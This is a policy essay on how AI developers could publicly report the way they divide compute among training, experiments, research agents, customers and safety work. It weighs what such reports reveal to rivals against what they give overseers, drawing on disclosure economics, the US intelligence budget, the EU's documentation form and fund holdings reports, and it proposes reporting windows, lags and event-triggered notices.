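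Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster, according to Brinsa. A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the missing material. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December for similar reasons. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy. He wrote that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

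Anthropic's willingness to accept this criticism suggests that it considers the information valuable. But a company would also accept the same criticism to hide something embarrassing, so the refusal is weaker evidence of what rivals would gain.

In an earlier case, the withheld information mattered much more to overseers than to rivals. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early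 warning threshold.

A rival would gain little from learning that the speed-up was 1.97 rather than just "less than 2", because the figure contains no information about how to achieve it. For an overseer, the exact figure helped distinguish a company comfortably below a threshold from one that might have passed it.

Anthropic evidently thought that publishing its safety share for a single week would do it little harm, and it was probably right. But that decision doesn't show how much harm publishing the full split every quarter would do.

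### The economics of keeping quiet

Some early economic theories implied that companies couldn't stay silent about their business for long, because investors would assume the worst of them. Every company with better news than the worst would therefore disclose it. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) explained why many companies stay silent by adding a cost to disclosure, such as the help it gives to competitors.

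Suppose a company could be worth anything from $0 to $10 billion, with every value equally likely, and only its managers know which. Publishing the evidence would cost it $1 billion in lost advantage. A company worth $2 billion would be left with $1 billion after publishing. It would also be valued at $1 billion if it stayed silent, because investors value a silent company at the average of all silent companies, which are those worth between $0 and $2 billion. Companies worth more than $2 billion therefore publish and the rest don't. The threshold is twice the cost, so at a cost of $4 billion only companies worth more than $8 billion publish, and at $5 billion or more none do.

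For compute reports, overseers take the place of investors, and the share of compute spent on safety might take the place of company value. Developers whose safety share looks good are then the most likely to publish it. If a developer doesn't publish, overseers can't tell whether it has a poor safety share or a valuable secret. Voluntary reports would also make the industry look better than it is, because the worst performers wouldn't report.

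Verrecchia's model assumes that disclosure costs a company the same amount whatever it reveals, which is less realistic for compute. A report is most useful to rivals when a developer has just changed how it divides its compute, so the developer has the most reason to skip that report, and the gap would itself be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that their governments were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

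Studies of redacted filings support the idea that companies will accept financial costs to keep secrets. US companies must attach important contracts to their public filings but may black out terms that would help competitors. In *Redacted Disclosure* (2006), Verrecchia and Weber found more of these redactions in competitive industries, and found that the shares of companies that redacted were harder to trade. In *Redacting proprietary information at the initial public offering* (2016), Boone, Floros and Johnson found that nearly 40% of companies going public redacted something, and that these companies sold their shares at larger discounts.

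These studies measure what companies give up to keep a secret but not what competitors would have done with it, which managers may overestimate. A competitor can also use a contract's prices and terms in its next negotiation, whereas a compute share is harder to act on.

Segment reporting, in which a company divides its results among its lines of business, resembles a compute split more closely. Until the late 1990s, American companies had a lot of freedom to combine these lines in their reports. A new accounting standard then made many of them report the divisions their managers used internally. Companies also had to restate earlier years, so researchers could see what the companies had been hiding.

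Researchers disagree about why some companies have hidden the results of individual business segments. *Managers' Motives to Withhold Segment Disclosures* (Botosan and Stanford, 2005) found that companies had concealed profitable businesses in less competitive industries, which is consistent with a fear of attracting rivals. *Segment Profitability and the Proprietary and Agency Costs of Disclosure* (Berger and Hann, 2007) found mixed evidence for that motive and better evidence that managers had hidden weak businesses from their own shareholders. Similarly, an AI developer that reports safety compute within a larger category to protect itself from rivals might also be protecting itself from criticism.

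*Mandated Financial Reporting and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) examines the effects of disclosure more directly, using two features of European law. Companies above certain sizes have to publish fuller accounts, and Germany began to enforce its publication rules much more strictly in the 2000s. The paper found that forced publication discouraged innovation. Other companies did learn from the accounts, but not enough to make up for the loss, and innovation became more concentrated among a few large firms.

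Jinhwan Kim and Kristen Valentine (2021) studied an American law that made most patent applications public 18 months after filing. In *The Innovation Consequences of Mandatory Patent Disclosures*, they report that innovation rose at companies whose rivals revealed more under the law and fell at companies that revealed more themselves.

Neither result transfers neatly to compute reports. A patent application describes an invention, which reveals far more than a percentage does. The European companies were mostly small private firms, some with a single product whose profits were visible in the accounts, while AI developers are few, large and heavily watched. The effects may still run in the same direction. A developer that has to report while its foreign rivals don't would give away information and get none in return. If all the leading developers reported, each would make up for some of that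 loss by learning about the others.

Some overseers might want to slow capability R&D and so welcome a decline in innovation. They would have more reason to worry if the work moved to developers that don't report, or if only the largest companies could afford to continue.

Disclosure can also benefit the developer. Large figures for chips and contracts may attract investors and staff, and may persuade a smaller rival to choose another market. But the percentage of compute given to each activity is easy to publish and hard to check, so rivals have more reason to doubt it than a signed contract for several gigawatts. A developer could, for example, count ordinary experiments as final training to make its next model look bigger.

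### Whether seeing a rival calms a race

Better information about rivals could slow a race or speed it up. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build a powerful AI system. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0, where its victory certainly ends in disaster, to 1, where its victory is perfectly safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The paper concludes that danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

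In the simplest case, two teams have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, and each thinks the other's victory is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a precaution level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its precaution level at half that capability. The winner's precaution level then averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67%. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team drops all precautions and the stronger team takes only as much precaution as its lead allows. The lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster is again 67%.

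AI developers already know a good deal about their own capabilities, so disclosure mainly tells them about their rivals'. This leaves the average danger unchanged but makes it depend on how close the developers are. A leader with a capability of 0.8 takes precautions of 0.4 if it can't see its rival's capability. It cuts them to 0.1 if it learns that the rival is at 0.7, and raises them to 0.6 if it learns that the rival is at 0.2. Disclosure is therefore risky when developers are close together, as the leading American ones seem to be.

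The history of the arms race is not reassuring either. In the late 1950s, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have well over a hundred intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The alarm about a "missile gap" faded, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

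Secrecy doesn't necessarily calm a race either. At the Beijing summit, Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu), warned against thinking that Chinese models had overtaken American ones. He suspected that the gap might be widening, partly because American companies keep most of their models closed. He was worried even though American companies hadn't published how they divide their compute, and publishing it might have confirmed his fear or eased it.

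A compute report can also show whether a rival has slowed down, which the racing model leaves out. Suppose two developers would each score 4 if both held back and 2 if both raced. If only one raced, it would score 3 and the other would score 0. Each should hold back only if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above two thirds. A credible report that raised its estimate of this chance from 50% to 90% would therefore give it reason to hold back. But if racing alone scored 5, each developer would do better by racing whatever the other did, and a report would slow neither of them unless breaking an agreement to hold back carried a penalty.

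## Reporting in coarser categories

Developers have a reason to publish less detail, because an overseer checking a slowdown needs only capability R&D's total share of compute, while a rival learns more from the breakdown of that share. Developers can merge categories, round the figures or sort them into bands, give shares without totals, publish a single ratio, state only whether a figure is above a threshold, or report their figures only as part of an industry total.

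None of these methods can add information. A reader with all six lines of the example developer's report can add three of them together, but a reader given only the sum can't recover the three lines. Coarser reporting makes sense only if rivals lose more from it than overseers do, which depends on what the overseers are trying to find out.

### Merging categories

Suppose the example developer merges final training, experiments and research agents into one line for capability R&D. That line rises from 60% of compute in the first quarter to 62% in the second, while the share for customers falls from 30% to 28% and safety stays at 5%. A rival can no longer see 15 points of compute move from experiments to final training, so it has no sign that a large run has started.

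An overseer checking a promise to slow down still has the information they need. An overseer tracking safety can still work out that its share of R&D compute fell from 7.7% to 7.5%. But an overseer who wants to know how much research AI is doing can no longer tell, because the agents' rise from 10% to 12% isn't visible in the total.

The developer can restore that answer by also publishing the ratio of agent compute to customer compute, which rose from 0.33 to 0.43. Multiplying this ratio by the customer share gives the agents' share, 10% and then 12%, so publishing both is equivalent to reporting the agents' share separately. The new run stays hidden because experiments and final training together took 50% of compute in both quarters.

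The ratio depends on what the developer counts as agent compute. Dean and Larsen define internal inference to include internal coding agents, evaluations and reinforcement learning rollouts (the attempts a model makes at tasks while it is training). Suppose rollouts made up 4 points of the example developer's final training in the first quarter and 10 points in the second. If the developer counted them with the agents, the ratio would go from 0.47 to 0.79. Overseers would think automation had risen sharply, and rivals would have a clue that a run had started. A ratio meant to track automation should leave out rollouts, and probably evaluations too, since testing increases before a release.

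Merging categories hides a large training run only if the run's chips come from other capability work. If the example developer had taken most of them from customers, its second-quarter allocation might have been 25% final training, 35% experiments, 12% agents and 18% customers. Capability R&D would have risen from 60% to 72%, giving a rival good reason to suspect a large run.

Merged lines do spare overseers some arguments about labels. Capability R&D comes to 60% in the first quarter whether experiments started by agents count as experiments or as agent compute.

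Merging categories doesn't help an overseer who wants warning of a new model in time to prepare safety tests. The overseer needs a separate figure for final training compute, which a rival could also use to predict the release. Merging that figure into a broader category would hide it from both.

### Rounding and bands

Rounding the example developer's figures to the nearest five points helps the wrong reader, because it removes the small line items and small changes that overseers tend to care about but preserves big changes such as the start of a large run. The second quarter becomes 30% customers, 25% final training, 25% experiments, 10% agents, 5% safety and 5% idle. The rise in the agents' share and the fall in the customers' share disappear, and the ratio of agents to customers is 0.33 in both quarters. The jump in final training is as clear as before.

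Ten-point bands hide less. In the first quarter, the developer would report customers at 30–40%, final training at 10–20%, experiments at 40–50%, agents at 10–20%, and safety and idle compute at 0–10% each. The lower ends of these bands add up to 90%, which leaves 10 points to spread over six categories. A reader who spreads them evenly estimates final training at 11.7% and experiments at 41.7%, both within two points of the true figures.

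The same method gives exactly 25% for both lines in the second quarter, when the lower ends add up to 70%. The overseer learns only that capability R&D was between 60% and 70% in the first quarter and between 50% and 80% in the second. Safety could almost double, from 5% to 9%, without leaving its band.

A small change can also look large when it crosses the edge of a band. The customer share fell by only two points, but it moved from the 30–40% band to the 20–30% band. Crossing the edge reveals nearly the exact figure, which the band was supposed to hide. A reader who knows that this share rarely moves by more than three points a quarter can conclude that it was probably within three points of 30% on both dates.

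Bands that widen in proportion to the figure, such as 2–4%, 4–8% and 8–16%, would work better for small categories, because a doubling would always move a figure into a higher band. They would still reveal the run, because it would move final training from 8–16% to 16–32%. Merging categories before applying the bands would avoid that.

### Totals, ratios, thresholds and industry figures

Publishing shares without totals hides growth from overseers, even when rivals can already estimate the fleet's size well. As a compromise, a developer could publish an index. Suppose the example developer's fleet had grown by 20% between the two quarters. Its capability R&D would have risen from 600,000 H100-equivalents to 744,000, which the developer could publish as a rise from 100 to 124. Overseers would see the growth, and rivals would not learn the size of the fleet. However, if the total for any one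 quarter leaked, rivals could convert the whole series into chip counts.

A ratio published alone reveals even less, and without the customer share beside it an overseer can't tell more agent compute from fewer customers.

A yes-or-no statement about a threshold reveals the least. The developer could state each quarter that capability R&D took less than 65% of its compute. This is all an overseer needs to enforce a 65% cap, but the statement would be the same whether the share was 64% or 20%. Similarly, Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research didn't show how close it was to doubling. A developer that issues many such statements with different thresholds is effectively publishing bands.

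The industry totals that Chan and colleagues suggest would hide each company's figure only if they covered enough companies. If the example developer used 620,000 H100-equivalents for capability R&D and its only competitor used 400,000, the competitor could subtract its own figure from the published total of 1.02 million to get the example developer's. With five developers of similar size, each could work out only the combined total of the other four. Overseers could use such a total to follow automation across the industry or to see that a company had broken a joint limit, but they couldn't tell which one. One company's cut could also cancel out another's increase.

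The table shows what each scheme would reveal about the example developer's two quarters.

| Scheme | Has capability R&D slowed? | Is safety keeping pace? | Is AI doing more research? | Leaks the new run? | Leaks the fall in customer capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full split | 60%, then 62% | 5% both times | Ratio 0.33, then 0.43 | Yes | Yes |
| Rounded to nearest five points | 60% both times | 5% both times | No change visible | Yes | No |
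| Ten-point bands | 60–70%, then 50–80% | 0–10% both times | Unclear | Yes | Yes, exaggerated |
| Capability R&D merged | 60%, then 62% | 5% both times | No answer | No | Yes |
| Merged, plus ratio | 60%, then 62% | 5% both times | Ratio 0.33, then 0.43 | No | Yes |
| Ratio alone | No answer | No answer | Ratio 0.33, then 0.43 | No | No |
| Statement that capability R&D is below 65% | Below both times | No answer | No answer | No | No |
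| Industry total | Industry only | Industry only | Industry only | Only with few members | Only with few members |

Overseers can answer all three of their questions from the merged report with the ratio, and the report does not reveal the run. It still shows that compute for customers is tight, which rivals would hear about anyway.

### Combining separate reports

Readers can undo some of this protection by combining separate publications. EconoTimes reported that AI-driven research took 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in its July snapshot. The company's share-offering filing later suggested that R&D was about two thirds of compute spending. Multiplying the two puts AI-driven research at about 8% of Anthropic's total compute, a figure the company had not published.

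The two figures cover different periods, and one is a share of compute while the other is a share of cost. If R&D's true share in the week of the snapshot was between 60% and 75%, the answer would be between 7% and 9%, so the mismatch matters less than the doubt about what the 12% measures.

According to another publication, Anthropic's compute bill for July to September was just under $10 billion, so 8% would be about $800 million. At $2 to $4.50 per H100-hour, that would pay for roughly 80,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents for the whole quarter.

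A rival can also recover the full split by subtraction. Suppose the example developer publishes the merged report with the ratio, and the rival learns from a data centre's power supply that a run is using about 250,000 chips. If the rival knows that the fleet is about 1 million chips, it can subtract the run's 25% and the agents' 12% from the 62% for capability R&D, which leaves 25% for experiments. A developer can also reveal the split itself if it merges categories differently for the public and for investors. Using the same categories in every publication prevents that, but it doesn't protect against information from outside.

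### The US intelligence budget

American officials spent years in court arguing that disclosing even one total for intelligence spending could help an adversary in this way. Since 1947 the government had hidden that spending inside other appropriations, mostly for defence. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, disclosed that the 1997 total was $26.6 billion after Steven Aftergood, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, sued. A few months later Tenet disclosed the 1998 total of $26.7 billion.

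When Aftergood asked for the 1999 budget request, Tenet refused. In *Declaration of George J. Tenet*, Tenet (1998) explained that he had judged the 1998 total safe to release partly because it had changed by less than 0.4%, too little to link to any particular programme. He also described how a foreign analyst could add up the lines in the public budget that looked like disguised intelligence spending and compare the sum with the official total. The analyst could test and correct this guess with each new total.

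A judge ruled for the CIA in November 1999. *Declaration of Steven Aftergood* quotes the passage in which the court said it had to defer to Tenet's view that publishing the total for a third year in a row would give "too much trend information". The ruling shows how far courts defer to intelligence agencies, but is weak evidence that a third total would have done any harm. Tenet's test also undermines itself, because if an agency publishes its total only when it has barely changed, a refusal suggests a large change.

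Aftergood sued in June 2002 to obtain the total intelligence budget for that year. In October, while the case was pending, Tenet told Congress that counterterrorism made up nearly 10% of the CIA's 2002 budget request. In *Declaration of George J. Tenet* (2003), he argued that he had released the percentage expecting the total to stay secret, so the total now needed more protection. The same argument supports publishing compute shares without totals, and it applies better to compute than to Tenet's own example. His percentage was of the CIA's request, but the secret total covered every intelligence agency, so multiplying them would have given only an upper limit on the CIA's counterterrorism request. A compute share and a developer's total refer to the same fleet, so multiplying them gives the amount of compute in that category.

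Aftergood replied that the 2002 total could not reveal a trend, because the government had withheld the totals for the years on either side. He also argued that the figure was out of date, and that nobody could break down a sum covering thousands of programmes. He pointed out that the Department of Energy routinely published its own intelligence spending. Secrecy News' *CIA, State Dept Split on Intel Budget Disclosure* (2002) reported that the government was divided, and that the State Department saw no significant threat in disclosing an annual total. In February 2004, the court again ruled for the CIA.

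Congress settled the matter in 2007 by requiring the government to publish the total for the National Intelligence Program, the larger part of the budget, within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* (2024) says that the president may waive or postpone publication if it would damage national security. ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, from the office that oversees the agencies, nevertheless lists a total for every year from 2007 to 2025. The total fell by 9% in 2013, when automatic spending cuts took effect, and rose by 9% in 2023. Both changes are more than 20 times the 0.4% that Tenet thought safe.

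A much bigger jump came in 2026. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* lists $50.0 billion for military intelligence, the smaller part of the intelligence budget. Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) reports that Congress provided $30.9 billion the year before, so the request is 62% higher. Opponents of disclosure had long warned that jumps like this could expose new programmes, as they might have exposed the U-2 spy plane. Foreign governments can now see that the United States plans a large expansion, but not what it will buy.

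They can't even be sure that the whole increase is new activity. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending* noted in 2007 that the Defense Department reportedly changed which projects it included in this budget from year to year. A jump in a merged compute category could likewise come partly from a change in how the developer defines the category.

The precedent suggests that publishing a developer's total compute would do limited harm, although nobody without access to secret information can know what foreign services learned from the budget totals. The precedent is less encouraging about oversight. The 9/11 Commission had recommended publishing the amount for each agency too, because the public could hardly judge priorities without it, but Congress required only the total. Members introduced bills to publish agency totals in 2014, 2015, 2018 and 2019, and none became law.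 Americans can see that intelligence takes about 11% of defence spending, but not how that money is divided between, say, satellites and spies. Overseers who saw only a developer's total compute would be in a similar position.

### Bands in the EU's documentation form

European regulators have used bands for AI compute itself. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI keep a *Model Documentation Form* for each model. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request parts of it, which they keep confidential. On the form, developers give some compute figures in bands for the national authorities and in finer detail for the AI Office.

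| Item | National authorities | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Under 1 month, 1–3, 3–6, or over 6 months | Days elapsed and chip-days, to at least one significant figure |
| Training compute | Order of magnitude | At least two significant figures |
| Energy used for training | At least two significant figures | The same |
| Compute for a benchmark inference task | At least two significant figures | The same |

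The number of parameters follows the same pattern. Developers report it to national authorities as one of eight bands, and to the AI Office to at least two significant figures. Companies that build products on the model get the parameter band but none of the items in the table.

The level of detail differs because national authorities mainly need the form to check high-risk products built on a model, and a rough size is usually enough for that. An order of magnitude also usually shows whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. Some cases remain unclear because the form doesn't specify whether a developer should record 9 × 10²⁴ as 10²⁴ or round it up to 10²⁵.

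The three-month boundary between training-time bands is awkwardly placed because it would separate GPT-4, which trained for 95 days, from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which trained for about 90.

The energy figure would let an official estimate training compute more precisely than the order-of-magnitude band does. The example developer's 90-day run on 250,000 H100s would use about 780,000 megawatt-hours, at 1.45 kilowatts per chip. From that figure, an official who assumed H100s and a utilisation of 15% to 35% could estimate that the run used between 2.9 × 10²⁶ and 6.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If the official didn't know the type of chip and allowed for more efficient Grace Blackwell chips, the top of the range would rise to about 1.2 × 10²⁷. The range would then span a factor of about four, compared with ten for the band. The energy figure and the 1–3 month band would also put the cluster's average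 power between about 360 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts. A regulator that wanted to prevent these narrower estimates of compute would have to report energy in bands too.

Each form covers one model and has no entry for a company's experiments, research agents or safety work, so it can't replace a compute report. But if the example developer published the merged report, a reader who also had the AI Office's figures for the new model could estimate how many chips the run used and subtract them from capability R&D.

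## Reporting later and less often

A developer that doesn't want to merge its categories can publish the full split later (a longer reporting lag) or average it over longer periods (a longer reporting window). A longer lag makes the figures older but no less precise, while a longer window obscures changes within each period.

Suppose the example developer's final run starts in the middle of the second quarter and raises final training from 10% of compute to 25%. Weekly figures would show the jump in the week it happened. The quarterly figure would be 17.5%, which could also result from a smaller run that lasted the whole quarter. Weekly figures published two years late would still show the week the run started.

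Long reporting windows also hide short-term changes that overseers want to see. A developer with a quarterly cap of 20% on capability R&D could devote 35% of its compute to that work in the first half of the quarter and 5% in the second, and still comply. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, describes conditional pacing, in which a company might slow down one week and not the next. A quarterly average couldn't show whether the company had slowed down in the right weeks.

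### A rival's warning time

Suppose a final training run starts on the first day of a window. The developer releases the model once the run and the testing after it are over, and publishes the report once the window has closed and the lag has passed. The gap between the two is the time a rival has to act on what it reads:

Warning time = run length + testing time − window − lag

If a training run takes three months and testing takes another three, a quarterly report published six weeks after the quarter ends gives 1.5 months of warning before the model's release. A weekly report published two weeks after the week ends gives about 5.25 months. With a six-month lag, neither report gives any warning, and the quarterly one appears three months after the release.

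Overseers who rely on the same public report face the same delay. With the six-month lag, they would learn that the developer had moved 15 percentage points of its compute into a run only after customers had been using the resulting model for three months. That is far too late to prepare safety tests, but the report would still help them judge whether the developer had kept a promise over the year.

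Few runs start on the first day of a window. A run that starts later leaves more time between the report and the release, but it also raises the average for that window less. If a rival notices a run only when it occupied at least half of the quarter, a run that starts in the first half is noticed in that quarter's report, 1.5 to 3 months before release. A run that starts in the second half is noticed only in the next report, zero to 1.5 months before release. The average warning is still 1.5 months.

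Testing time matters more because it varies so much. OpenAI trained GPT-4 for about three months and released it about seven months after training ended. A quarterly report with a six-week lag could have given 5.5 months of warning, and hiding the run until release would have required a seven-month lag. A developer that needed only one month of testing would have released its model before the same report appeared. Any fixed lag will therefore be too short to hide some models until release and longer than necessary for others.

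One remedy is for the developer to publish its total compute for capability R&D within weeks and the breakdown of that total when the model comes out. The breakdown would also need a deadline of perhaps a year, because some models, like Meta's Behemoth, never come out.

### Timings in use and proposed

Anthropic's July snapshot covered only one week and was published 59 days later, a moderate lag. Dean and Larsen's fortnightly reports would each cover two weeks and list any discrepancies that an independent auditor couldn't resolve. A shorter lag would probably leave more discrepancies on that list, since the auditor would have less time to resolve them.

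Company accounts are slower. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) covered the split of Anthropic's first-half compute bill at the end of October. The split was an average over six months and came out almost four months after that period ended. The company's third-quarter bill was public by the middle of November, about six weeks after the quarter ended, which is a normal lag for the quarterly reports of listed American companies.

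The table applies the formula to each schedule, in months, for a three-month run with three months of testing.

| Schedule | Window | Lag | Run becomes visible after | Warning before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, two weeks late | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| Dean and Larsen, if two weeks late | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Anthropic's July snapshot | 0.25 | 1.95 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Quarterly, six weeks late | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
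| Quarterly, six months late | 3 | 6 | 9 | None (3 months after release) |
| Anthropic's first-half accounts | 6 | Almost 4 | Almost 10 | None (almost 4 months after release) |

Neither of Anthropic's disclosures listed final training separately, so their timing would matter only if the company used the same timing for a full breakdown of its compute.

A short window is useful only if the figures are accurate enough to show a change from one report to the next. Dean and Larsen think heavier auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even at a company under strong pressure to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a fortnightly report would show the start of the example run but not the two-point rise in the agents' share. Averaging over a quarter would remove errors that vary at random from week to week, but not the error from a job that the company misfiles every week.

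### One chosen week

Accurate figures for a single week can still mislead. Anthropic's window closed on 20 July, four days before the company released its Opus 5 model (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*). The last days before a release may be unusually heavy in safety testing, in which case 6% overstates the normal share, or in last-minute capability work, in which case 6% understates it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic picked the week to look good, and 6% would be an unlikely choice for that purpose.

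A less scrupulous developer could choose which week to publish. Suppose its safety share averages 5% and varies from week to week with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the weeks are independent and roughly normally distributed, the highest share in a quarter's 13 weeks will be about 6.7% on average. By publishing that week as a sample, the developer could make its safety effort look a third larger while reporting only accurate figures.

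A developer could also change what it runs during the reporting week. It could schedule a month's worth of safety evaluations for that week, or hold back capability experiments until the week was over. Fund managers call a similar practice window dressing, in which they trade shortly before the reporting date so that the published portfolio looks better than the usual one.

An auditor who picks the week at random after the quarter ends prevents both tricks, though one random week would still miss the average by about a point in this example. Four random weeks would cut the error to about half a point. Reports with no gaps between them, like Dean and Larsen's, leave no period to choose. A quarterly average published with the highest and lowest weeks would expose a sprint under a cap, but it shouldn't cover final training, because the highest week would reveal the run.

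Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, which carries a Reuters story. Regular publication would help show how developers' priorities change over time, which Wheatley describes as one of the company's reasons for tracking compute. The Reuters story also gives the disputed 12% figure as safety's share of the research that AI carried out, as IT之家 did, which weakens the case for EconoTimes' reading.

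### What delayed portfolios are still worth

Investment managers have published their allocations late for decades, and researchers have measured the value of the old data. Managers who control at least $100 million of American listed shares must file Form 13F within 45 days of the end of each quarter, listing what they held on the quarter's last day. The managers' complaint is much like the AI developers'. Other investors can copy a portfolio without paying for the research behind it, or guess the next purchases and buy first. Chicago Booth's *Return on Your Research Investments* describes the second danger at the fund company Vanguard, where a trader who knew a fund's largest holdings and saw new cash arriving could work out which shares it was about to buy.

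Frank, Poterba and colleagues (2004), in *Copycat Funds*, estimated what investors could have earned by copying high-fee mutual funds in the 1990s, when funds had to disclose their holdings only twice a year. For a limited sample of these funds, they calculated the returns of imaginary funds that bought the same assets as soon as each disclosure appeared. The original funds earned more before expenses, so knowing their holdings had become less valuable by the time the public saw them. After expenses, the copycats did as well, and possibly better, because they had no research to pay for.

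How well copying a fund works depends on the fund's past performance. CFA Institute (2013) summarises a later study of funds from 1985 to 2008, in which copies of past winners trailed the originals by 0.11 percentage points a month, while copies of past losers beat the originals by 0.09. The best tenth of funds went on to beat the worst tenth by 0.56 points a month, so a copier of the winners gave up only about a fifth of that advantage. Gallagher and Lee, who studied fund managers in a setting without compulsory disclosure, also found that copies of the top managers did significantly worse than the originals. They found a drawback for overseers too, because holdings published at intervals understated the top managers' performance and risk, and longer intervals tended to make the difference larger.

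These studies measure ordinary holdings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can let managers leave sensitive positions off the form, usually for up to a year. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, in *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide*, collected the filings from 1999 to 2007 in which managers eventually revealed those positions. Their sample has 1,554 such filings by 232 institutions, compared with 52,272 ordinary filings by 3,134 institutions. Hedge funds made 56% of the confidential filings, and the funds that made them hid about a third of their portfolios by value.

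Over the twelve months after the end of the quarter, the hedge funds' hidden shares beat their disclosed ones by 5.2% to 7.5% a year, depending on how the researchers adjusted for risk. So the most valuable information was still worth something long after the normal 45-day reporting delay. Window dressing is a weak explanation for the secrecy, because the hidden shares had recently performed relatively well, though they were also riskier.

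The regulator's refusals provide a cleaner test because they forced some funds to publish before they wanted to. When that happened within 180 days of quarter-end, the shares rose about 1% more than the market in the days around publication. When funds chose to publish after a similar delay, the price didn't react significantly. The funds had already sold 73% of their hidden positions by the time they revealed them.

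Portfolio data therefore seems to lose its sensitivity once the plan behind it is complete, which can take much longer than 45 days. For compute, this favours tying publication of a run's figures to the model's release. The comparison probably overstates how useful old compute figures would be to rivals. A Form 13F names the exact shares to buy, and anyone can buy them within minutes, whereas a compute split doesn't name the methods, and a rival may need months to free the chips for its own run. However, Frank and colleagues note that copiers may benefit the original fund by pushing up the price of shares it already owns, while a developer gets no such benefit from a rival that catches up.

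Agarwal and colleagues describe two incidents in which exceptions to a publication rule went wrong. In August 1997 Warren Buffett's filing left out his company's well-known 8% stake in the bank Wells Fargo, which he had reported confidentially. Investors thought he had sold it, and the bank's shares fell 5.8% in an hour. A developer that withholds one line of a compute report should mark it as withheld, or readers may assume the figure is zero. In August 2007 the hedge fund company D. E. Shaw filed a blank form, arguing that others were copying its strategies. The regulator refused its request for confidentiality in October, and ten days later the company published 3,991 positions worth $79 billion. It had still gained 76 days of secrecy. If AI developers could apply for longer lags, a slow regulator would give them extra time even when it refused their requests.

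### When research speeds up

If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, they now improve as much in six months as they used to in a year. Publishing a compute split six months late could therefore protect a developer as well as publishing it a year late once did, because rivals would be studying a strategy the developer may have dropped.

When AI shortens development, overseers lose as much warning time as the developer saves. If AI helped cut both the example run and the testing after it to 1.5 months each, the quarterly report that appears six weeks late would come out 1.5 months after the release instead of 1.5 months before it. The developer would gain secrecy without changing its reporting. Training runs have been getting longer so far, but testing could shrink quickly if AI systems do more of it.

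The delay also matters for a slowdown meant to gain a limited amount of time. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability R&D from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of progress in which AI improves AI, by about a year. If a developer broke the cap on the first day of a quarter, a quarterly report with a six-month lag would not reveal it until nine months of that year had passed.

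A rule could avoid this by setting the maximum window and lag as a fraction of the time developers have recently taken from the start of a run to release. The limits would then shrink as the industry sped up. Such a rule would be more complicated than a fixed date, and a developer could dispute when each run started.

### Notice triggered by events

Most weekly reports would contain nothing an overseer needed to act on. The alternative is to publish later and less often, but require immediate, confidential notice of specified events. The EU's AI Act already requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. Similarly, in American securities law, a rule separate from Form 13F requires investors to disclose a stake in a company once it passes 5%, even if they have permission to leave it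 off the form.

A developer might have to notify a regulator within a week if it started a training run that it expected to exceed 10²⁶ operations, or if the share of its compute spent on safety fell below an agreed level. IFP's proposed conditional policy depends on somebody learning promptly that a company has crossed the threshold.

Suppose the example developer starts its run on 1 April and releases the model on 1 October. The regulator receives the notice by 8 April and has almost six months to prepare. The public and the developer's rivals can read the second-quarter report in mid-August, or at the end of December if the lag is six months. A weekly public report would give the regulator no more time than the notice does, but it would alert rivals more than five months before the release.

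Operations are a better trigger for reporting training runs than share of compute, which could miss a large run at a fast-growing developer. The rule should add together all the runs that contribute to the same model, because a developer could otherwise split the training into several runs that each fall below the threshold. For shares of compute, such as those for safety or capability R&D, the rule should compare the current figure with the last one the developer notified, not with the previous month's. Otherwise, if the rule required notice of a five-point change, a developer could move 15 points of compute over five months, three points at a time, without triggering it.

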